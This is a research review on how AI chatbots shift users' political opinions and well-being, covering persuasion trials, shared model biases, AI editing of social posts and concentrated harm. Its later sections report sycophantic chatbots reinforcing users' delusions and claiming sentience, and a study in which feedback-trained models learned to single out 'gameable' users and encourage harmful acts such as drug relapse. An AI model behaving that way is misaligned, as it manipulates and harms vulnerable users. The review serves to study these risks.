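Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary emphasising benefits, one emphasising harms, or no summary. The summaries shifted attitudes toward what they emphasised by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). Effects on people's intentions and policy support were weaker, and for the summaries emphasising benefits they could be due to chance.

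This experiment is a better guide than most to what AI adds, because its comparison group saw ordinary search results. But Xu and colleagues deliberately slanted their summaries toward one side. A real summary that presents both sides should have a smaller effect.

Advice can change what people do without changing their opinions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants were asked to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the advice had serious consequences, more than 60% said they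 had followed it.

These are people's own reports, and some may have exaggerated to please the researchers. The trial also doesn't show how many would have done the same thing after talking to a friend. Discussing a problem left people feeling slightly worse than discussing a hobby did, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Between 6% and 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, whichever kind of conversation they had. Without a control group, researchers might have attributed this worsening to the advice.

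AI writing help can influence people who have never used a chatbot. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote another version from their notes, their draft or just a rating of how strongly they agreed. The writers could edit the AI version freely but did so only 23% of the time. Readers who didn't know which version was which thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confidence (by 7.8 points).

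In a later experiment with 7,996 new readers, the AI-written paragraphs changed opinions by 1.41 points more than the human-written ones. Nobody had told the models to make the writers sound more extreme, and most writers disliked the idea. Warning the writers about this did not measurably change how often they edited the text.

Röttger and colleagues measured the effect on readers, not on the writers' own beliefs. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which writers drifted towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool. By contrast, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave people suggestions for improving their messages in political arguments. They found that the conversations got better but opinions on policy stayed the same. The difference may be that these suggestions dealt with how people talked to each other and didn't favour either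 side.

### How much of the effect lasts

Several of the experiments contacted people again, after anything from a month to 10 months.

| Experiment and measure | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, agreement with a policy | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, average of three opinion questions | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, share who supported the tuition policy | 5 weeks | about 38% |
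| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, agreement with a policy | 5–10 months | 14% |

The two rows from Chen and colleagues describe the same people, so the result depends partly on which question they were asked. Support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about five points higher after five weeks.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, 2,782 participants from the contest between humans and AI rated their statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), so anywhere from 3% to 26% of the original effect may have remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

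As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants saying what researchers wanted to hear, so some people really did change their minds. But a developer who used the immediate effect to estimate the chatbot's influence on an election 10 months away would overestimate it about sevenfold, even if the experiment otherwise matched real life.

### Why a paid conversation overstates everyday influence

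In other respects, the experiments differ from ordinary use. Participants agree to spend a quarter of an hour on a subject that someone else chose, which most people don't want to do. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta, offering $1 for a conversation about politics, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 of them, less than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

Study participants may also differ from ordinary users. Chen and colleagues judged from the transcripts that their survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from the Meta adverts. In ordinary use, people choose their own topics. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent caps may be undecided and looking for guidance, and could move further than the average participant. Someone who already supports a cap and wants better arguments for it might hardly move at all.

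In most of these experiments, people hear only one side. A voter in a real campaign hears the other side too, and might even put its arguments to the same chatbot. People may also be wary of the chatbot itself. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased.

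Nobody has a reliable figure for the total discount. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in their experiment would survive if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. These were guesses about adverts, so they are an even rougher guide to chatbots.

### The minimal-effects objection

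Research on political campaigns gives a reason to expect the lasting effect to be close to zero. In 2018, Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the chatbot experiments, and David Broockman published *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, a paper on 49 field experiments. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that real-world persuasion often has very little effect. In 2020, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reached a similar conclusion about political advertising from 59 experiments.

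A political message has to reach someone and hold their attention before it can convince them. Campaigns spend heavily on reaching voters and holding their attention, and many of the voters they reach have already decided. A chatbot that is very good at convincing people doesn't solve either problem. Hackenburg and colleagues make much the same point about their own results, and add that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is.

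David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, told *Scientific American* that the findings go against the view that people's political opinions are extremely hard to change. The findings do show that opinions can move when people pay attention, but the objection is mainly that this rarely happens outside an experiment.

Ordinary chatbot use removes part of the cost of exposing people to persuasion. Chen and colleagues had to pay for each conversation, but more than a billion people already use ChatGPT every week, and no one who wants to influence them has to pay to bring them there. A user who asks whether rent caps work has chosen the topic and probably wants to read the answer. A company that controls the model can change what millions of such users read without buying adverts.

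This reply works only for topics that users bring up, unless the chatbot changes the subject. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, suggested to Science News that a chatbot might answer a question about dinner by mentioning that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Such a remark would reach more people, but it is very different from 14 minutes of argument. The minimal-effects objection is therefore strongest for well-known candidates in a general election and weaker for a question such as the rent cap, which many voters will not have thought about until they look it up.

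### From the laboratory to the population

These results can replace some of the invented numbers in the rent cap example. Suppose five million voters each have one conversation about the cap with a chatbot whose answers lean slightly in favour. The calculation starts from the 13-point rise in support that Chen and colleagues measured straight after a conversation.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
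|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support in the experiment, in points | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| A slight lean instead of an attempt to persuade | × 0.1 | × 0.2 | × 0.5 |
| Ordinary use instead of a paid study | × 0.01 | × 0.14 | × 0.6 |
| Share left on polling day | × 0.15 | × 0.25 | × 0.4 |
| Share that search results would not have caused anyway | × 0.25 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Lasting effect per conversation, in points | 0.0005 | 0.046 | 1.56 |
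| Extra votes from five million conversations | about 25 | about 2,300 | 78,000 |

The discount for ordinary use comes from the 12 experts, and the share of the effect left on polling day comes from the follow-ups. The other two discounts are guesses. A slight lean should matter less than the one-sided summaries that Xu and colleagues tested, but nobody in these studies measured how much less. The steps may also overlap. People in the follow-ups had spent weeks or months hearing other views, so the decay already includes part of the effect of competing messages.

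The extreme columns are unlikely, because all four discounts would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of roughly 130 to 15,000 votes. Even 15,000 votes would change the result of only a very close referendum. If the developer trained the model to argue for the cap as hard as it could, the first discount would no longer apply and the middle estimate would rise to about 11,000 votes. More conversations would also raise the estimate, although the effects of repeated conversations with the same person may not accumulate.

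Most of the uncertainty comes from the experts' guesses about ordinary use. A developer could replace those guesses with a measurement by giving randomly chosen users more balanced answers, then surveying both groups about their opinions. In the middle column, the immediate difference between the groups would be about 0.36 percentage points, and an experiment would need about 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruiting that many people is impractical for most researchers, but they would be a small fraction of ChatGPT's weekly users. Participants would need to agree to take part, which Facebook never asked users to do in its emotion experiment.

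## When shifts cancel and when they reinforce each other

The estimate of 2,300 extra votes for the rent cap assumed that the chatbot leaned the same way in all five million conversations and that each voter had only one. It also left out any effect of voters talking to each other. If the lean had varied at random between conversations, the total would have been close to zero. If voters had come back every week, or if an AI had also edited the posts they read from their friends, the total could have been much larger.

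### Shared bias

Suppose a conversation about rents moves each person's opinion up or down by a different amount, and these amounts have a standard deviation *s* of 5 points. If the shifts are independent and centred on zero, they mostly cancel. The average shift across *N* people has a standard deviation of *s*/√*N*, which is 0.005 points for a million people.

The shifts are not independent if the model has a *shared bias*, meaning a tendency that pushes many users in the same direction. Let *r* be the correlation between any two users' shifts. The variance of the total is then made up of *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

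*Var(mean) = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]*

As *N* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same.

| Users | Typical average shift if r = 0, in points | Typical average shift if r = 0.01, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 0.0002 | 0.50 |

If the shifts of any two users have a correlation of 0.01, which is too weak to notice between two people, the shifts of a billion users cancel no better than those of 100 independent users would.

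If we repeated the exercise for many policy questions, the model's answers to each one would have some lean that affects everyone who asks. Each person's shift would also depend on how they phrased the question and what they already thought. The correlation is the share of the variance in these shifts that comes from the lean. In the last column of the table, the lean is typically half a point, as in the rent answers, and the personal part is about 5 points. When enough people ask, the personal parts cancel in the average, leaving the half-point lean.

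### Whether different models lean the same way

Competition between developers could make these leans cancel too. The same formula applies, with models in place of users. If four equally popular models leaned independently on each question, their average lean would typically be half the size of a single model's. If their leans had a correlation of 0.9, the average would typically be only about 4% smaller than a single model's.

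The correlation seems to be high on many political issues. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from four families to write about 212 political issues in *IssueBench*, using 1,000 templates based on real users' requests. Even when the requests named an issue without taking a side, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently for or against 111 of them. The researchers then compared how often each pair of models wrote for, against or neutrally about each issue, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The least similar pair averaged 0.02. The clearest differences were on Chinese politics, where Qwen, the only family developed mainly in China, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions that the other models criticised.

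Some of this similarity is harmless. Twenty-five of the issues involve hateful ideologies or crimes such as domestic violence, and few people want a model that argues both sides of those. But on 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered the same questions on a website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of these, and on 10 they took a more extreme position than voters of either party. For example, Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, but the share of the models' texts that opposed it was about 50 percentage points higher than the share that supported it.

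Other tests found a similar lean. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared popular models with German parties and found a bias towards left-leaning parties that was strongest in larger models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-play scenarios and scored them on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but its scores varied so much that the difference from zero could be due to chance.

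*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found more disagreement between models, which often took opposite sides. When an issue involved countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Such a bias could cancel out in a worldwide average while pushing most people within each country the same way.

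Models also share factual mistakes, so checking one against another is less useful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

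It is less clear whether different models produce similar ideas when there is no right answer and no side to take. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models gave strikingly similar responses to 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that the similarity measure was too lenient. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of responses that expressed different ideas passed the 2025 paper's similarity threshold because they answered the same request. The 2025 paper's own pairs passed two to three times as often, so there may still be a real effect, but the critique does not settle this.

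### Repeated conversations with one user

A shared bias can also add up within one person. Suppose each week's conversations add *d* points to a user's opinion, and a fraction *k* of the earlier shift survives from one week to the next. The total is *d* after one week, *d* + *kd* after two and *d* + *kd* + *k*²*d* after three. It eventually settles at

*d ÷ (1 − k)*

where the amount that fades each week equals the amount added. If each week adds 0.2 points and 90% survives, the total settles at 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 points, or ten times the weekly push. The user gets halfway there in about seven weeks. If the conversations stop, half of the shift is gone about seven weeks later.

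The total depends heavily on how much of the shift survives from one week to the next. If 80% survives, the total settles at 1 point, and if 95% survives, it settles at 4. At 99% it would reach 20, although that would take years.

Follow-ups to the persuasion experiments suggest how much of a shift lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36–42% of the effect was left after a month. If the effect fades at a constant rate, about 80% of it survives each week, and the total shift from a weekly push of 0.2 points would level off at about 1 point. But at that rate less than 1% would be left after five months, and Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 paper that 14% was left after five to ten months, so part of the shift seems to fade quickly and part much more slowly.

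Nobody has shown that any part of a push is permanent, but if the slow part never faded, the total would have no limit. Suppose 14% of every push were permanent and the rest faded fast enough to match the one-month result. A push of 0.2 points a week would then add up to about 2 points after a year and keep growing by about 1.5 points a year. This calculation combines experiments that used different models, and the share left in the longer follow-up could have been as low as 3%.

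There is even less evidence about whether *d* stays constant. Familiar arguments may become less persuasive, but someone who comes to trust the chatbot may be easier to influence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed misinformation with an AI for a month. The rate at which they agreed with the AI rose from a little over 20% to 28.5%, though they also questioned it slightly more at the end than at the start. The conversations did reduce belief in misinformation, so agreeing more often may have been a sensible response to an AI that was usually right.

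Researchers have begun to collect data that could settle some of this. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) reports on 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same model about the same topic, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion. Comparing these ratings could show whether the fourth conversation had less effect than the first. But the study had no comparison group of people who didn't talk to an AI, and the ratings are people's own impressions of how much they changed. The 770 were also the only ones who remained of the 2,644 who registered, and people who complete four long conversations may respond differently from people who give up.

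Li and colleagues hypothesize that repeated conversations with a chatbot might influence people more than repeated posts in a social media feed. Their reasons are that a chatbot can write a new reply to a user's latest objection, and can work out what the user worries about, remember it, and use it when the user asks about something else. They propose this in a position paper and do not test it.

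The two longer studies they cite had mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignment had no significant effects on well-being or related outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

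### AI between people in a social network

The cases so far involve a user alone with a chatbot, but AI can also edit what people write to each other. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool that rewrote users' posts, before discontinuing it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical model of what happens when a slightly biased AI edits what people write across a whole network.

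They started from a standard model by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. Everyone has an original opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In each round, people form a new opinion by averaging their original opinion with the opinions they see other people express:

*new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen*

The weight λ is called stubbornness. At 1, people ignore everyone else, and at 0 they forget their original opinion entirely.

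Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI that changes each opinion before others see it. In the simplest version, it pulls every opinion towards a neutral point ν, which is the one opinion it leaves unchanged:

*opinion seen = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × ν*

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on the rent cap, stubbornness is 0.1, the AI's neutral point is 0.8 and *m* is 0.9. The AI turns an opinion of 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a push of 0.03. After reading each other's edited posts, people hold an opinion of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.527.

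In the next round, people's opinions start at 0.527, and the AI shifts what they write to about 0.554. Their opinions rise to 0.549, then 0.567, and eventually settle at about 0.642, so the AI's push of 0.03 produces a total shift of about 0.14.

The arithmetic is the same as for weekly conversations. Each round preserves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the existing shift and adds 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027, so the total settles at 0.027 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.142. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks where everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them. The final shift in the average opinion is the one-off push multiplied by

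*(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]*

In the example this is 0.9 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.7. The multiplier falls quickly as people become more stubborn.

| Stubbornness | Final shift | Multiple of the one-off push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.142 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.012 | 0.4 |

When stubbornness is 0.5 or more, the network makes the push smaller. Having the AI edit only some posts reduces the shift less than one might expect. If the AI edited only 60% of the posts each person reads, the final shift in the first row would still be about 0.105.

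The amplification happens only because the AI edits every round of posts. If it edited just the first round, opinions would rise to 0.527 and then drift back to 0.5, because everyone keeps giving some weight to their original opinion. In this model, a network also does not amplify the effect of a chatbot that people only consult in private. If private conversations permanently raised everyone's original opinion by 0.03, the average would end up exactly 0.03 higher, however much people talked to each other.

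### Measured biases and simulated networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether real models push opinions in this way by having nine models from five families improve or draft social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, and scored the posts before and after with software trained to recognise a text's stance. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, shifted the posts it improved towards the "in favour" side on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards the "against" side on atheism. Models from the other families had largely similar biases.

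The main analysis left out the many posts that changed sides, because users would probably not publish them. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of posts against feminism into posts that the software classified as in favour of it, and made the opposite change in only 0.4% of cases. For OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%.

Some of these changes look like misunderstandings. One writer sarcastically called cracking summer ice alarming and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Another model, from the Ministral family, rewrote the post as if the alarm were sincere and replaced the hashtag with a call for climate action. The scoring software also makes mistakes. It correctly classified only 82% of human-written posts about feminism, so human readers might find a smaller bias.

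The biases in editing were only moderately correlated with the opinions the models expressed directly (*r* = 0.41), so asking a model for its opinion would not have revealed all of them. For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism when asked, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

The researchers then simulated the spread of opinions on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, using the changes they had measured in Gemma 3 12B. The final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the AI's average one-off push. This was the highest result from many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions, and it came from the simulations on abortion in which the AI edited every post by 60% of users. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal and the AI favoured the smaller one.

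The simulation used a real network and real edits, but it assumed how people would behave. In it, the 60% never reject an edit, and readers take each edited post as the writer's true opinion. The first assumption is closer to the truth than it may seem, since writers in the experiment by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues edited the AI's version only 23% of the time. However, the multiplier depends mainly on how stubborn users are, and nobody has measured that on a real platform.

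The size of the final shift also depends on the rules for how people respond. In a variant of the simulation, people became less stubborn as the opinions around them moved away from their own. This made the final shift smaller, although in the main simulations less stubborn populations shifted further. The factor of 8.9 is therefore better as evidence that large amplification is possible than as a forecast for any real platform. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users to measure the effect directly.

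### What weakens or redirects the effect

The biases of competing models partly cancel if they lean in different directions. On abortion, at least one widely used feature leans the opposite way from Gemma. The social network X has a button that asks Grok to explain a post, and Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016. Grok's statements supported the pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than the pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this to a line in X's instructions telling the model to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without that line, the lean was no longer statistically significant.

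Two equal and opposite shifts cancel completely only if they reach the same number of people. If a model with 80% of users pushes them up by half a point and its rival pushes the other 20% down by half a point, the average still rises by 0.3 points. People who use only one of the models also keep the shift it gave them.

News, books and arguments with friends who don't use AI also pull opinions back. If people in the network example gave 20% of their attention to a news source that stayed at 0.5, taking that attention from each other's posts, the final shift would fall from 0.142 to 0.057, the same effect as raising stubbornness from 0.1 to 0.3. But Li and colleagues cite research on social media in which exposure to opposing views increased political polarisation.

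People can also resist influence that they recognise. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a warning before an AI tried to change their minds, and concludes that such warnings help. This is encouraging for cases where a model argues openly, but it is less clear that a warning would help with a half-point lean in answers that all look reasonable, because the user has no particular claim to suspect.

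Users may also choose AI systems that agree with them, or use a sycophantic one that adapts to their beliefs. Li and colleagues note that people choose media partly based on their existing views, and that what they read then influences what they choose next. They suggest the same could happen with AI, but there is little direct evidence about how people choose chatbots.

If chatbots do push people further toward the views they already hold, the shifts would partly cancel across the population while growing in individuals. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a rent cap by one point among everyone who favors it and lowers it by one point among everyone who opposes it, and the two groups are the same size. The average opinion stays the same and no votes change, but the groups end up two points further apart.

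## How a few vulnerable users can carry most of the harm

Average well-being, like average opinion on the rent cap, can stay the same while individuals change. For example, most users might gain a little while a few lose a great deal. Their share of the total harm depends on how widely users differ and on whether the same people tend to have several kinds of bad luck.

### Why harm concentrates

The harm to one user is roughly a product:

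*harm = exposure × susceptibility × severity*

Exposure is how much risky conversation a person has, susceptibility is how strongly they respond to it, and severity is how much damage the response does in their circumstances. For example, a false suspicion about a neighbour does little harm if the person mentions it to a friend and drops it, but can do a great deal if they live alone and act on it.

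Suppose each factor is ten times its usual level in one user out of ten, independently of the other two. Among 1,000 users, 729 have no raised factor and suffer one unit of harm each. One user has all three raised and suffers 1,000 units. Total harm is 6,859 units, so this one user bears about 15% of it, more than the 729 combined.

Real differences between people are a matter of degree. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent influences tends to follow a bell curve. Harm then follows a *lognormal* distribution, which means that its logarithm is normally distributed. The spread, *s*, is the standard deviation of that logarithm. The share of all harm that falls on the worst-off 1% is

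*share = Φ(s − 2.33)*

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x, and 2.33 is the point that only 1% of the curve exceeds.

| Spread, s | Harm one standard deviation above the median user | Share borne by the worst-off 1% | Users who bear half of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times the median | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 37% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 20 times | 75% | 0.13% |

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when a few extreme cases make up a large share of the total. Multiplying three factors with a spread of 1 each is enough to produce one. If the factors are independent, their product has a spread of √3, or about 1.7, and the worst-off 1% bear 28% of the harm. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the spread is about 2.4 and the share is 55%. If all three always rise and fall together, the spread is 3 and the share is 75%. Some correlation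 is likely, since a lonely person may talk to a chatbot for longer, trust it more, and have nobody to notice that something is wrong.

Nobody has measured *s* for harm from chatbots. The lognormal distribution also assigns some harm to every user, when in fact many suffer none and some benefit. The table therefore only illustrates how concentrated harm could be.

There is better evidence that some kinds of use are very unevenly spread. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for signs such as affection or seeking support in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users showed a typical sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Talking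 to a chatbot about feelings can expose users to harm, but it is not itself a harm.

### What an average effect of zero can hide

Suppose a chatbot lowers the well-being of 1% of users by 30 points on a 100-point scale and raises everyone else's by 0.3 points. The average effect is about zero. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, the chatbot would leave about ten people much worse off. This harm could be hard to detect because some people in the comparison group would get worse too. In the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 6% to 8% of people in each group got worse.

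If 6% of people would get much worse without the chatbot and 7% with it, a trial needs about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, researchers could not tell which of the 7% the chatbot had harmed, because they never see the same person both with and without it.

Harm is much easier to detect when researchers know which users are vulnerable. Suppose that everyone the chatbot harms belongs to the most isolated 5% of users. Among them, the share who get much worse rises from 6% to 26%, and a trial that recruited only people this isolated would need about 50 in each group to detect that increase.

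However, the researchers must choose the subgroup in advance. If they test 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% level and the chatbot affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will seem affected. Li and colleagues warn that a badly designed search for subgroups can produce unreliable findings.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the four-week trial that reported no significant effects from the kind of chatbot people were assigned. It is the largest experiment described here on weeks of chatbot use, with 981 people in the analysis. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics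 or topics of their own choice.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but socialised less. It is unclear whether the chatbot caused either change, because there was no comparison group without one and the time of year could also explain the changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by time spent, the clearest declines in socialising and increases in dependence were among the heaviest users.

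This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not rule that out. The researchers also first measured dependence and compulsive use after the first week, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

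The random assignment does show that a chatbot's design affects how long people use it. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, 42% more than the 4.4 minutes that text users spent. If the extra minutes were harmful, the engaging-voice group should have done worse, but the type of chatbot made no significant difference overall. This is only weak evidence that time is harmless, because the gap was under two minutes a day and a friendly voice might have benefits that offset the harm.

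Fang and colleagues also looked for traits linked to worse outcomes. People who had used companion chatbots before, or who trusted the AI more, tended to be more dependent on it at the end of the study. People who avoided their own emotions tended to be lonelier. Among heavy users, those assigned non-personal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own topics. A developer looking for dependence only in emotional conversations might therefore miss someone who consults the chatbot about every decision. The researchers made many such comparisons and treated the results as ideas to test.

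The trial provides much less evidence about severe outcomes. The team recruited 2,539 people, and 61% did not complete the study. A person in crisis may well have been among those who stopped answering questionnaires. An outcome that affects one user in 10,000 would probably not have occurred among the 981 who completed it.

### How agreement can feed a delusion

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot might strengthen one. Folie à deux is a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Three of the paper's authors work at Microsoft or Google DeepMind.

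In their account, human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so training on those ratings makes models more agreeable. A user who voices a suspicion then gets a confident, sympathetic reply that supports it, and states the suspicion more firmly in the next message. The model adapts its next reply to a conversation that now contains the stronger claim and its own earlier agreement. Meanwhile, the user may come to see the chatbot as a friend and spend less time with people who would disagree. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) questions the term "AI psychosis" but accepts this risk, and stresses that users lose the doubts that friends, relatives or clinicians might raise.

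Dohnány and colleagues expect some people to be more at risk, including people with psychosis, who often form confident beliefs from very little evidence, and people with social anxiety, who may prefer a companion who cannot reject them. To test the feedback loop, the researchers simulated 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a worried employee and the other a chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed both copies how to behave, in some cases telling the chatbot to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation is better evidence about models than about patients.

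The loop may not require a vulnerable user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to simulate a perfectly rational person who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability equal to her current belief in it, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An honest chatbot picks one of two facts at random, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. A sycophantic chatbot picks or invents whatever evidence best supports the opinion she has just stated.

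The user believes the chatbot is honest, so each reply multiplies her odds for the side it supports by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood after 12 more replies for it than against it. This happens in less than 1% of simulations with an honest chatbot, but in about half with one that always flatters her, because the outcome then depends on which opinion she happens to express early on. Even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic, the rate is clearly higher than with an honest chatbot.

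Chandra and colleagues simulated users who all had the same mind and the same starting belief, yet some became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. Fewer users were misled when the chatbot could only choose among true facts, or when users knew it might be sycophantic, but some still were. The simulation shows that a spiral does not require an unusually susceptible user. It does not show how often spirals happen in real life, since the simulated user has no friends, reads no news and discusses a single question 100 times.

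Records of real conversations are consistent with the loop. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who considered their own chatbot use harmful or whose families did. Using an AI classifier that they checked against their own judgements, the researchers found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

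The logs average about 20,600 messages per person. If users wrote half of those, someone sending 26 messages a week, the ChatGPT average in mid-2025, would need almost eight years to write as many. Conversations also tended to last longer after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship. This kind of correlation between exposure and susceptibility makes harm more concentrated, although Moore and colleagues cannot tell whether such messages prolonged the conversations or people who were already absorbed wrote more of them.

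Many of the 19 came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions. They also didn't compare the 19 with people who came to no harm. If sycophancy is almost as common in everyone else's conversations, it could still be a cause, but it would not explain why these 19 people became deluded and others did not.

### How training can single out vulnerable users

In the examples so far, the chatbot treats everyone in much the same way, but some people respond worse. Training can also produce a model that behaves worse towards the people most likely to be harmed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models to earn approval from simulated users, much as a developer might train a model on thumbs-up ratings.

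In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded encouragement to do it. Their descriptions typically implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving the rest appropriate advice. This result did not depend on describing gameable users as gullible.

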